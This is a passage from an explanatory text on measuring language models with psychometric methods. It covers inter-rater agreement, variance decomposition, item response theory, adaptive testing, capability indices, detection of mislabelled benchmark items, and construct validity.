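If these judges agree on 88% of the explanations, kappa is only 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. With more categories, chance agreement is usually lower. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), two people sorted records into eight classes and agreed on 86.3% of them, which gave a kappa of 0.81.

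Kappa can also measure how well an LLM judge agrees with people. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems respond to physical risks, tried five candidate judges and chose GPT-5. GPT-5's kappa with the consensus of two human experts was 0.87 on one part of the benchmark and 0.86 on the other. Replacing it with either of two other models changed one of the main scores by about one percentage point on average.

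Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count a small difference on a numerical scale as less disagreement than a large one. The three LLM judges in *AlienBench* reached an alpha of 0.91. But the benchmark's rankings shifted with the wording of the prompt, so close agreement among judges does not guarantee the other kinds of reliability.

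### Splitting the variance in a score

A single reliability figure combines all the sources of error. Generalizability theory, an extension of the classical model, separates them. For example, if assistants A and B take a communication test under two wordings of the instructions, with two runs for each wording, the theory can be used to separate the variation due to wording from the variation between runs of the same wording.

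| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 70, 66 | 62, 58 | 64 |
| Assistant B | 74, 70 | 82, 78 | 76 |

The eight scores average 70 and have a variance of 56, which divides exactly into three parts:

- The assistants' averages, 64 and 76, each lie 6 points from 70. The model therefore contributes 6² = 36.
- A averages 68 under one wording and 60 under the other, and B averages 72 and 80. Each of these lies 4 points from that assistant's own average, so wording contributes 4² = 16.
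- Each run lies 2 points from the average for its assistant and wording, so random sampling contributes 2² = 4.

If only the model's part counts as true-score variance, the reliability of a single run is 36/56, or 0.64. Running each assistant four times under one wording cuts the sampling part from 4 to 1 but leaves the wording part at 16, so reliability rises only to 36/53, or 0.68. Spreading the four runs across four wordings divides both parts by four and raises reliability to 36/41, or 0.88. A real analysis would need far more than eight scores and would correct for the noise in the averages.

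The same reasoning shows how long a test should be. If new questions are as good as the old ones and their errors are independent, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a test K times as long, where ρ is its present reliability:

ρ(K) = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Suppose a ten-question test has a reliability of 0.6 and its developers want 0.9. Solving for K gives (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.1) = 6, so they need 60 questions. They would need 27 to reach 0.8.

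Adding questions doesn't reduce an error that affects all of them at once, such as one caused by an odd instruction at the top of the test. Evaluators have to vary the instruction. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) varied the wording and the order of the answer options to see how consistently the same questions came out as hard for a given small open model. With one wording and one order, the reliability of these difficulty estimates was never above 0.65. On three of the four benchmarks, averaging over 32 prompt set-ups raised it to at least 0.91 wherever it had started at 0.2 or more.

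### One test-taker or a population

To use any of these statistics, researchers must decide what counts as a test-taker. This is obvious with people, but an LLM can answer the same question a thousand times, play a different character each time, or exist in several fine-tuned versions (copies that developers have trained further). Wang and colleagues point out that researchers could treat the resulting data either as repeated measurements of one person or as single measurements of many people.

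Reliability can depend heavily on what researchers count as a person. Suppose they give several models the same set of personas, such as a retired teacher or a young lawyer, and the scores have a variance of 10 between models, 30 between personas and 10 between repeated runs. If each persona counts as a person and the researchers study one model, the reliability is 30/(30 + 10), or 0.75. If they want to compare models and assign a persona at random each time, the persona variance becomes error, and the reliability is 10/(10 + 30 + 10), or 0.2. The choice also affects the sample size, since a comparison of eight models with 100 personas each has a sample of eight, not 800.

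Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers could treat a system as one person if its answers vary about as little as one person's do from day to day, and as a population if they vary as much as answers from different people. They leave open how much variation is enough to count as a population. Another problem is that the variation depends partly on the temperature setting, so the same model could count as one person at a low temperature and as a population at a high one.

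Their other suggestion, a multilevel analysis, is more workable. It estimates the variance due to prompts, personas and models separately, as in the example of assistants A and B. Researchers then don't have to settle what a person is, but they still have to decide which differences they want to measure and which prompt changes are noise. Wang and colleagues expect a paraphrase to add random variation, which affects reliability, whereas a persona may bring in a second construct that shifts all the scores in one direction, which affects validity.

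Li and Ni recommend that if a published result names a setting, as "two-shot accuracy" does (the prompt contains two solved examples), evaluators should report each value of that setting separately. If the result doesn't name the setting and any value would do as well as another, they should average over it. On one set of science questions, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no solved examples and trailed by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two results puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons, but 15 of them involved Llama-3.2-3B. On the science questions, its accuracy recovered when the two examples were presented as earlier turns in the conversation. Much of the apparent instability therefore came from Llama-3.2-3B's poor performance with a particular prompt format.

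### How much bias scores depend on the prompt

The same problems affect tests of values. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) used five questions with the same meaning to ask eight LLMs whether they agreed with each of 200 statements expressing stereotypes. In 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the answer changed at least once across the five questions.

That figure overstates the effect of wording, because some answers change even when the prompt doesn't. To measure this, the researchers compared three wordings with three identical calls for 320 combinations, all at temperature zero. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and in 6.3% with identical ones, so more than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording could be run-to-run variation. The difference of about four percentage points is probably real, but its 95% interval is wide, from 1 to 7.5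 points.

Rewording changed the models' overall bias scores by 5 to 14 points, depending on the model, but had less effect on their ranking. Four of the five wordings each reversed the order of at most one of the 28 pairs of models, compared with the overall ranking, and the fifth reversed four pairs.

Changing the task had a larger effect. Gan and colleagues turned the same 200 statements into four kinds of task, three of them modelled on established bias benchmarks, and 9 of the 28 pairs of models swapped places in the bias ranking at least once. Some of these models had similar scores, but in five pairs the evidence ruled out a tie both when one model ranked ahead and when the other did. Human reviewers found serious faults in 17 of the 200 converted questions they checked, but removing those 17 left all nine reversals in place. A buyer who wanted the less biased of two models could therefore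 choose differently depending on which benchmark they used.

Gan and colleagues also tested the remedy from the worked example, which is to spread a fixed number of runs over more prompts. With 200 answers per model, an audit using a single prompt template gave a score 10.6 points away from the model's average over 360 templates. Drawing the 200 answers at random from all the templates reduced the error to 1.9 points. However, the researchers chose the 360 templates themselves, and nobody knows how closely these match what users type.

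### Getting easy questions right every time

An average can also hide occasional failures on questions that a model usually gets right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On single tries, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly.

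The stricter score credits a family only if all 16 answers are right, with four tries at each of the four variants (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). By this measure, the same five models averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

A drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than chance alone would produce. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The errors must therefore cluster, with models getting most families right every time and failing repeatedly on a few. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Yet the best five models solved every family when one success in four tries was enough, so they could do these tasks, but not every time.

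The exam probably overstates how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. The exam also isn't evidence that people are more consistent than models. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models.

Kelly and colleagues also use "reliability" in a different sense from the psychometric one. They measure how dependable a model is, whereas a reliability coefficient describes how well a test separates one test-taker from another. A model that gave the same wrong answer 16 times would score zero on the exam, although its answers would be perfectly repeatable.

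### A fault in the test or a fact about the model

Wang and colleagues ask whether unstable test results for an AI system should lead researchers to revise the test or developers to fix the system.

Test builders usually respond to inconsistent answers by revising the test. *The Quine Test* (2026) started with 200 candidate items, each a choice between two short options, and kept 110. One condition for keeping an item was that at least five of six models usually kept their choice when the order of the two options was swapped. This makes sense if the aim is to describe stable preferences. With people, an item that gets a different answer each time is often ambiguous, so little is lost by dropping it.

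With an AI system, dropping such items can remove what a user needs to know. Patients won't all describe their chest pain in the same words, and an assistant whose advice depends on the order of the symptoms is dangerous even if its advice is good on average. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies a principle from software engineering, that a reliability claim should name the users and the conditions of use. On that view, an assistant could be reliable for a clinic that always fills in the same form but unreliable for patients who write in their own words.

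Developers can also reduce the instability, which is further evidence that it comes partly from the models. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that frontier models made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months.

The two views call for different treatment of the same data. If people also find a question ambiguous, the question is at fault and researchers should rewrite it. If people understand every version the same way but the model doesn't, the variation is a result, and researchers should publish it next to the average. The variation matters especially in tests of values. One model might agree with each stereotype under two wordings out of five, while another agrees with two stereotypes out of five under every wording. Both can have the same bias score, but the second has fixed views on particular groups, and the first may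 have no settled tendency.

### Why a reliable score can measure the wrong thing

Low reliability makes validity hard to demonstrate, because noise weakens correlations. If two constructs correlate at 0.8 and each test has a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.6), or 0.48. In 1904, Spearman proposed correcting for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The correction fails when the reliabilities are poorly known. Li and Ni applied it to two measures of how hard images are for a model to learn, and in 70 of 100 image classes the corrected correlation was beyond 1, which is impossible.

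High reliability, however, doesn't establish validity, as the earlier example of counting words showed. In the classical model, the true score T is only an average over repetitions, so it includes anything that affects the score in the same way every time, such as an LLM judge's tendency to score longer answers higher. A personality questionnaire can also give the same result every time without predicting what a model does.

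Truong and Koyejo use a stricter definition of validity from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom. Under it, a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Repeating the test can't show that either condition holds.

In their bias audit, Gan and colleagues had the models choose an answer and explain it, and three LLM judges decided whether the explanation endorsed the stereotype. The choice and the explanation conflicted in 34.2% of 7,959 responses. In nearly all of these, the model picked the stereotyped option but gave an explanation that didn't endorse it. Some of the tasks require a choice between set options, so a model may pick the stereotyped one without agreeing with it. Even if a model gave the same choice and explanation on every run, researchers would still not know which of them, if either, measures its bias.

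## Item response models: estimating ability and question difficulty together

If an LLM answers 60% of a test correctly, the score alone doesn't show whether the LLM is weak or the questions are hard. Classical test theory can't separate the two because its true score is an average on one particular test. Item response theory (IRT) estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together on a single scale.

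### From one parameter to three

The simplest version is the Rasch model. It gives the probability P that a test-taker with ability θ (the Greek letter theta) correctly answers an item of difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The probability of a correct answer, P, depends only on the gap between ability (θ) and difficulty (b). When the two are equal, P is 50%, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. An LLM with θ = 1 passes an item with b = 0 73% of the time and an item with b = 2 27% of the time. On an AI benchmark, b describes how hard a question is for the LLMs that took it, which may be only weakly related to how hard people find it.

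The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 2, the same LLM passes the easier item 88% of the time and the harder one 12% of the time. If a is close to zero, strong and weak LLMs do about equally well on the item, so it is almost useless for estimating ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) found in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* that many low-discrimination items had the wrong answer marked as correct.

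The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, for success that doesn't come from ability:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

An LLM that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so the guessing parameter c is usually near 0.25 for these questions. A question that leaked into the training data of weak LLMs could also have a high c.

| Chance that an LLM with θ = 1 passes | b = 0 | b = 2 |
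|---|---|---|
| a = 1, no guessing | 73% | 27% |
| a = 2, no guessing | 88% | 12% |
| a = 1, c = 0.25 | 80% | 45% |

### Estimating the parameters

Researchers don't know the abilities or item parameters in advance, so they estimate both from a table that has a row for each LLM, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. They search for the abilities and item parameters that make this table most probable. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) alternate between the two in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. They hold the item parameters fixed and improve the abilities, then hold the abilities fixed and improve the item parameters, and repeat until the estimates settle.

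Under the two-parameter model, two LLMs with the same number of correct answers can get different ability estimates. Suppose a test has four items, all with b = 0, two with a = 2 and two with a = 0.5. One LLM passes only the two items with a = 2, and another passes only the two with a = 0.5, so both score 50%. The best-fitting ability is the θ at which the expected score equals the actual score when each item is weighted by its a. The first LLM has 4 weighted points out of 5, which gives θ = 0.86. The second has 1 out of 5, which gives θ = −0.86.

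This can change rankings. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) ranked more than 3,000 LLMs by ability and by accuracy, and between 23% and 31% of them moved more than ten places between the two rankings, depending on the benchmark. Ten places is a small change in a list that long, though, and the ability ranking is better only if the estimates of a are good.

### How precise an estimate is

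An item's information measures how much one answer to it narrows down θ. Without guessing, it is

I = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information is highest when its difficulty matches the test-taker's ability, so that P = 0.5. At that point, the information is 0.25 if a = 1 and 1 if a = 2. The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information from all the items. Sixteen matched items with a = 1 have a total information of 4, which gives a standard error of 0.5. If a = 2 for all sixteen, the standard error is 0.25.

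If the sixteen items with a = 1 are three units too easy for the LLM, it passes each of them 95% of the time. Each item then adds only 0.045 to the information, and the standard error is about 1.2. A benchmark on which all the leading LLMs score 95% therefore ranks them poorly. Guessing also reduces information. For the LLM with θ = 1 and the item with a = 1 and b = 2, a guessing floor of 0.25 cuts the information from 0.20 to 0.09.

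### Adaptive testing

Since the best items for one LLM are too easy or too hard for another, it makes sense to choose them during the test. An adaptive test works like this:

1. Start with a provisional ability estimate, usually θ = 0.
2. Calculate the information of every unused item at that estimate, and give the LLM the most informative one.
3. Re-estimate θ from all the answers so far.
4. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the test has reached its maximum length. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

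In this invented run, every item has a discrimination of a = 2. An ability estimate based only on a single correct answer would be infinite, so the test starts by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. That assumption counts as one unit of information.

| Item | Difficulty | Answer | New estimate of θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | Right | 0.52 | 0.75 |
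| 2 | 0.5 | Right | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The fourth item should have a difficulty of about 0.6. Each item adds at most one unit of information, so reducing the standard error to 0.3 takes at least eleven items. A fixed test of items with b = −2 would need about 460 items to reach the same standard error.

Li and colleagues built such a test with the three-parameter model. Their program picks each item at random from the five most informative, to avoid relying too heavily on one type of question, and uses at least 30 items and at most 500. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, it needed an average of 41 items out of 5,600. The ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by an average of 0.16, on a scale from about −3 to 3. Researchers can shorten a test this way only after calibration, when they estimate the item parameters. Li and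 colleagues calibrated theirs with 90% of their LLMs, each of which had answered every item.

Hofmann and colleagues applied the two-parameter model to LLMs still in training. They calibrated the items of six benchmarks on 102 LLMs, then tested 61 to 94 saved snapshots of each of six other LLMs. They judged each evaluation method by how close an LLM's rank on one benchmark was to its rank on another benchmark of the same ability, and by how much its score varied between consecutive snapshots.

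| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random items | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Ability from random items | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Ability from adaptive items | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, estimating ability instead of accuracy slightly improved the prediction of ranks but did not reduce the fluctuation. Selecting the items adaptively halved it. Adaptive selection also reduced the average number of mislabelled items, from 0.75 in a random set of 100 MMLU items to 0.01 in an adaptive set.

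IRT can also produce a short test that gives every model the same items. Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues built one in 2025, called metabench, by calibrating six benchmarks on more than 5,000 LLM records and keeping the most informative items. Hofmann and colleagues compared metabench with their adaptive test at the same length, an average of 143 items per benchmark. Metabench predicted ranks almost as well (a rank error of 8.7, against 8.6 for the adaptive test), but its scores fluctuated about three times as much.

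### Putting different tests on one scale

Suppose two LLMs take entirely different items and each gets half of them right. Under the Rasch model, the LLM whose items had difficulty b = 2 has an ability of about 2, and the one whose items had b = 0 has an ability of about 0.

This comparison works only if the difficulties are on the same scale, and every IRT scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted probabilities, and neither does doubling them all and halving every discrimination parameter a. Researchers therefore must set the zero and unit by convention, for example by giving the test-takers a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

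Suppose one group of LLMs takes a test in 2025 and a newer group takes a different test in 2026. If the newer group scores higher, either the LLMs have improved or the questions are easier, and no calculation can determine which. The usual solution is to include some of the same questions, called *anchor items*, in both tests. For example, three anchors might have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2 on the 2025 scale and −1, −0.5 and 0 on the 2026 scale, which has its own zero and unit. Doubling the 2026 difficulties and adding 2 gives the 2025 difficulties. The same conversion applies to abilities, so a newer LLM at 0.5 on the 2026 scale is at 3 on the 2025 scale.

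Anchor questions have to stay equally difficult over time. If they have leaked into training data, newer LLMs will do better on them for a reason other than ability, and the converted scores will exaggerate progress.

This problem arises in practice when benchmarks keep adding questions. *Data*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Newer test-takers attempted all 1,055 problems, while older ones attempted only the 713 or 880 that existed at the time. Test-takers can also serve as anchors. Li and colleagues calibrated their items in separate batches of at least 100, which saves computing time, and then aligned the batches using the LLMs, which had all answered every item.

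### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale of this kind treats each benchmark as if it were one item. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method from 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Four-fifths of the possible combinations were missing, but the benchmarks overlapped enough to link almost any two models. Epoch AI now uses the approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model with capability C has an expected score of

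1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α (alpha). Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, but with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. On WeirdML, the shallower one, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from an expected score of 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI it needs about 13. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its own level, and WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

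Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores therefore have no margin of error, and the margins for all other models are relative to them. A score of 160 is meaningful only in relation to other scores on the scale, and Epoch AI notes that a model's score can shift slightly when new results come in for other models.

Some evidence suggests that the capability score does more than summarize the benchmarks it combines. Ho and colleagues compared it with the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The capability score accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. But faults in the benchmarks also affect the score. Developers can train for particular benchmarks, and Ho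 and colleagues think that the difficulty of the newest ones is probably overestimated, since hardly any models did well on them.

### Finding wrong answer keys

IRT can also be used to check the questions. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined 20,986 items from seven benchmarks using the answers of 114 LLMs. They added a fourth parameter, a ceiling d, which is the chance that an arbitrarily strong LLM gives the answer in the key:

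P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For a sound item, d should be near 1. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. If the fit is better with d at 0, stronger LLMs are *less* likely to choose the keyed answer, and the key is probably wrong. One item they found asked about business etiquette in Japan, and the answer keyed as better was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

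Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. Of the 874 items for which the second version fitted better, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. GPT-5.4 compiled the reference for these figures from the judgements of several strong LLMs, so the check is partly circular, because the method also flags items on which strong LLMs disagree with the key. Much of the benefit is also available without IRT, since counting how many of the ten best LLMs disagreed with the key was right for 91.5% of its top 200 items.

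Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B is a reward model, a program that rates the answers of other LLMs during training. On the flagged items, it agreed with 78% of the mislabelled keys, while other reward models agreed with 38%. It may have seen the benchmark data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks, but its answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Reasoning length and answer probabilities

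Scoring a response as right or wrong yields little data, and the response may have taken a lot of computing time to generate, so some researchers have tried to get more information from each one.

In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add to IRT the length of an LLM's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. They treat this length much as psychologists treat the time a student spends on a question. Accuracy depends on ability, length depends on a second trait called speed, and the model estimates the correlation between these traits. Among more than 80 open LLMs tested on four mathematics benchmarks, the more able ones wrote longer reasoning. Length therefore carries some information about ability, and the combined model predicted answers to unseen questions better than ordinary IRT did.

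Using length in this way can bias estimates of ability. Suppose the correlation between ability and speed is −0.6. If an LLM's reasoning is short enough to put its speed one standard deviation above average, its expected ability is −0.6 before we consider its answers. The answers outweigh this starting point on a long test, but a short test could make an LLM trained to be concise look weaker than it is.

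Takayama and Shimizu score each LLM on a question by the probability it assigns to the correct option. Two LLMs that assign it 60% and 95% would both get a 1 in the usual table, but here they get 0.6 and 0.95. In simulations that started with 100 LLMs scored right or wrong, adding 50 scored by probability improved the estimates of the item parameters slightly more than adding 100 scored right or wrong.

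The two kinds of data agreed less closely on real results. For 22 LLMs on two leaderboards, right-or-wrong scores tended to give higher ability estimates than probabilities did. Most of the gap disappeared when Takayama and Shimizu counted the most probable option as the LLM's answer. The probability-based method also can't be used for many of the strongest systems, because their developers don't release the probabilities or the systems reason at length before they answer.

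### Where the assumptions fail

The models above assume that a single ability accounts for the results. This is a fair approximation for broad comparisons, because most benchmark scores rise together. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and only slightly lower, 0.68, between benchmarks in different categories. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes what remains after removing general capability, and calls it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four abilities instead of one, partly because some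 tasks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single difficulty rating fits both.

The assumption can also fail within one benchmark. Takayama and Shimizu analysed each subject in MMLU separately. In high school psychology, one component explained 64% of the variance in the items. In abstract algebra, it explained only 26%, and 46 of the 100 questions had no discrimination, so an estimate of ability in abstract algebra from this set would mean very little.

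Researchers can test whether an IRT model fits, but few have done so for LLMs. Li and colleagues ran the standard check on their own short test and two earlier ones, metabench and tinyBenchmarks. Metabench's model fitted well on two benchmarks and poorly on TruthfulQA. The tinyBenchmarks model fitted very badly on all five benchmarks, which is unsurprising because its developers had estimated up to 15 traits from only 395 LLMs.

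IRT also assumes that, among test-takers of the same ability, success on one item does not predict success on another. Questions about the same passage violate this assumption, as do near-copies of a question. If ten items are the same item in different words, the formula counts the same information ten times and gives a standard error less than a third of the correct size. One remedy is to add a term for how well each LLM does on each group of related items, as in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026). Tasks for AI agents pose another problem because an early mistake can make the rest of the task harder. Agents also rely on a scaffold, the software that gives an LLM its tools and manages its steps, so the estimated "ability" partly reflects the scaffold.

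The third assumption is that the chance of success only rises with ability. Qu and colleagues enforce it by not allowing the discrimination parameter *a* to be negative. This keeps the results easy to interpret, but it can hide the pattern that Land and Bikel use to find wrong answer keys, since an item on which stronger LLMs do worse will seem to have no discrimination. The assumption is harder to defend for behaviour than for knowledge, because a propensity such as risk aversion may be best at a middle level. This is relevant to safety benchmarks, to which researchers have begun to apply IRT, as in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026).

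### Calibrating on a few related models

Large educational tests are calibrated on thousands of students, whereas AI benchmarks tend to have few test-takers and many items. Stanford AIMS Lab reports that its collection has results for 48 LLMs on the 12,257 questions of MMLU-Pro, and for only seven on the 58,492 questions of BBQ, the test of social stereotypes.

Under the Rasch model, each answer carries at most 0.25 units of information about an item's difficulty, b, so with N test-takers the standard error of b is at least 2/√N. This minimum is 0.29 with 48 LLMs and 0.76 with seven. Halving it takes four times as many LLMs. Takayama and Shimizu point out that asking the same LLM again doesn't help much, because it makes that LLM's result more precise without adding a test-taker.

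Public leaderboards list thousands of LLMs, but many are fine-tuned versions of the same few, so a large sample can provide less information than its size suggests. Suppose 1,000 LLMs come from 50 families of 20, and their errors on an item correlate at 0.5 within a family. The sample then provides only about as much information as 95 independent test-takers (1,000 divided by 1 + 19 × 0.5). Land and Bikel dealt with this by leaving out near-duplicates, so that no two LLMs in their sample had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more.

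The LLMs available as test-takers are also unsuitable for many purposes. Most of these studies use open LLMs, many of them small, because researchers can run them or download their answers. Items that none of these LLMs solved all get the same maximum difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues point out that an adaptive test will quickly give a stronger LLM those items, which it can't rank by difficulty. They recommend recalibrating regularly. LLMs improve so fast that parameters from 2025 are probably of little use for ranking the best systems of late 2026.

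IRT models can be hard to fit to large datasets. Qu and colleagues tried a standard IRT program on 2,211 LLMs and six sets of benchmark items, and it failed to reach a solution on the four largest sets. Their own method worked on all six and ran at least 41 times as fast as the best alternative.

### The same questions in other languages

If difficulty is a property of the question, it should stay the same when the question is translated. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested this with 568,900 responses. The study ran 102 LLMs on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 LLMs on Global MMLU, with 400 questions in seven languages. It fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter models separately in each language and, for Global MMLU, in each of six subject areas, then compared how the items ranked on each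 parameter.

| Average rank correlation between languages | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (Rasch model) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Guessing floor | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | about 0.10 | about 0.10 |

Difficulty estimates were moderately consistent across languages, but discrimination estimates were hardly consistent at all. Random error doesn't fully explain this, because the two- and three-parameter models gave similar results when the researchers refitted them to separate halves of the LLMs within one language. Estimates were more similar between related languages. For the mathematics problems, difficulty rankings correlated at 0.72 between German and Russian but at 0.19 between French and Telugu.

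Some of the disagreement could arise because LLMs are worse at some languages, so Dhar and colleagues also looked for differential item functioning (DIF), which is when an item is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. DIF can also be used to compare people with machines, but here the groups were the same LLMs working in different languages. The researchers used the quarter of the items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors. After adjusting for each language's overall difficulty, they found that 48% of the tested mathematics items and 32% of the Global MMLU items were significantly harder or easier than in English. For these items, the chance of a correct answer changed by about 38 percentage points on average. Swahili had the most flagged items on Global MMLU, at 69%.

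The choice of IRT model matters for short tests. Dhar and colleagues used each model to select the most informative half of the items in one language, then checked whether those items ranked LLMs in another language as the full benchmark did. They tested this on LLMs left out of the calibration. On the mathematics problems, all three IRT models did well, with correlations of about 0.95. On Global MMLU, the correlation was 0.88 for the Rasch model, 0.78 for the model that adds discrimination, and 0.73 for the three-parameter model, which also adds guessing. Even within a single language, items selected with the three-parameter model reached only 0.69 on Global MMLU, about the same as randomly chosen items.

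The models with more parameters had fitted the original answers better in most cases, so this looks like overfitting. Each Global MMLU analysis had only about 67 questions and 103 LLMs. Choosing items by their average accuracy, without IRT, worked as well as the Rasch model. The extra parameters are probably not worth including when building a short test using data from about 100 LLMs.

All the LLMs in the study had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and both benchmarks were translated from English, so larger models or questions originally written in other languages might give different results. Difficulty rankings agreed more across languages in science and medicine than in business, the humanities and the social sciences. Questions about fairness or empathy are likely to depend on culture at least as much as questions in those last three fields, so each item in a translated test of either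 would need to be checked.

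## Construct validity: whether benchmarks measure the concepts they name

An item response model estimates each LLM's level on a trait, but it doesn't show what the trait is. The test's developers name the trait. When they say the test measures bias, they are claiming that differences in bias explain why models score differently. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports that claim.

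### From a property of the test to a reading of the scores

In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists treated validity as a fixed property of a test. According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, they expressed it as a statistic and asked whether test scores correlated with some other measure. For example, an employer could compare scores on a wooden-block test with workers' later output without needing to know what the test measured. This method needs an outside measure that everyone accepts, which psychologists lacked for anxiety and nobody has for fairness in a chatbot.

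Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", which is the set of its expected relationships with other constructs and with things people can observe. Researchers validate a test by checking whether its scores fit the network.

Their example is a made-up test X, which correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. Test X might measure either academic ambition or proneness to anxiety. Its scores also correlate at 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These low correlations make ambition an unlikely explanation, so they are as informative as the high ones.

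A low correlation between two tests of the same construct is harder to interpret, because either test could be faulty or the idea of the construct could be wrong. People may also mean different things by the same word. If one researcher counts only open attacks as aggression and another also counts hidden hostility, the second may accept a test as valid on the same evidence that leads the first to reject it.

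Messick later widened the idea in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. He thought that separating content, criterion and construct validity gave a fragmented picture. In his view, all the evidence bears on what the scores mean and whether they justify a particular use, given its social consequences. He also wrote in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) that validity is a matter of degree, and new findings can raise or lower it.

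Theorists now generally treat validity as a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the test itself. A high score on school arithmetic problems can be good evidence that an LLM solves such problems but poor evidence that it reasons well in general. Borsboom's causal definition is stricter. It counts a test as valid only if differences in the attribute cause differences in scores, and a useful test can fail to meet that condition.

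Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even in psychology, few researchers have checked their measures against a nomological network, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Kinds of evidence

Cronbach and Meehl describe several kinds of evidence for construct validity, and Messick adds the consequences of using a test. All of these have counterparts in AI evaluation.

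- *Content.* Items should represent everything the construct covers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its authors choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score says little about arithmetic with large numbers, which LLMs find difficult.
- *Response processes.* Researchers can look at how test-takers reach their answers. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a fault this way in bAbI, a set of short reasoning questions. The instructions demand a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions ask for a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that obeys the instructions gets these wrong, and 47 of the 53 models they tested failed all 52.
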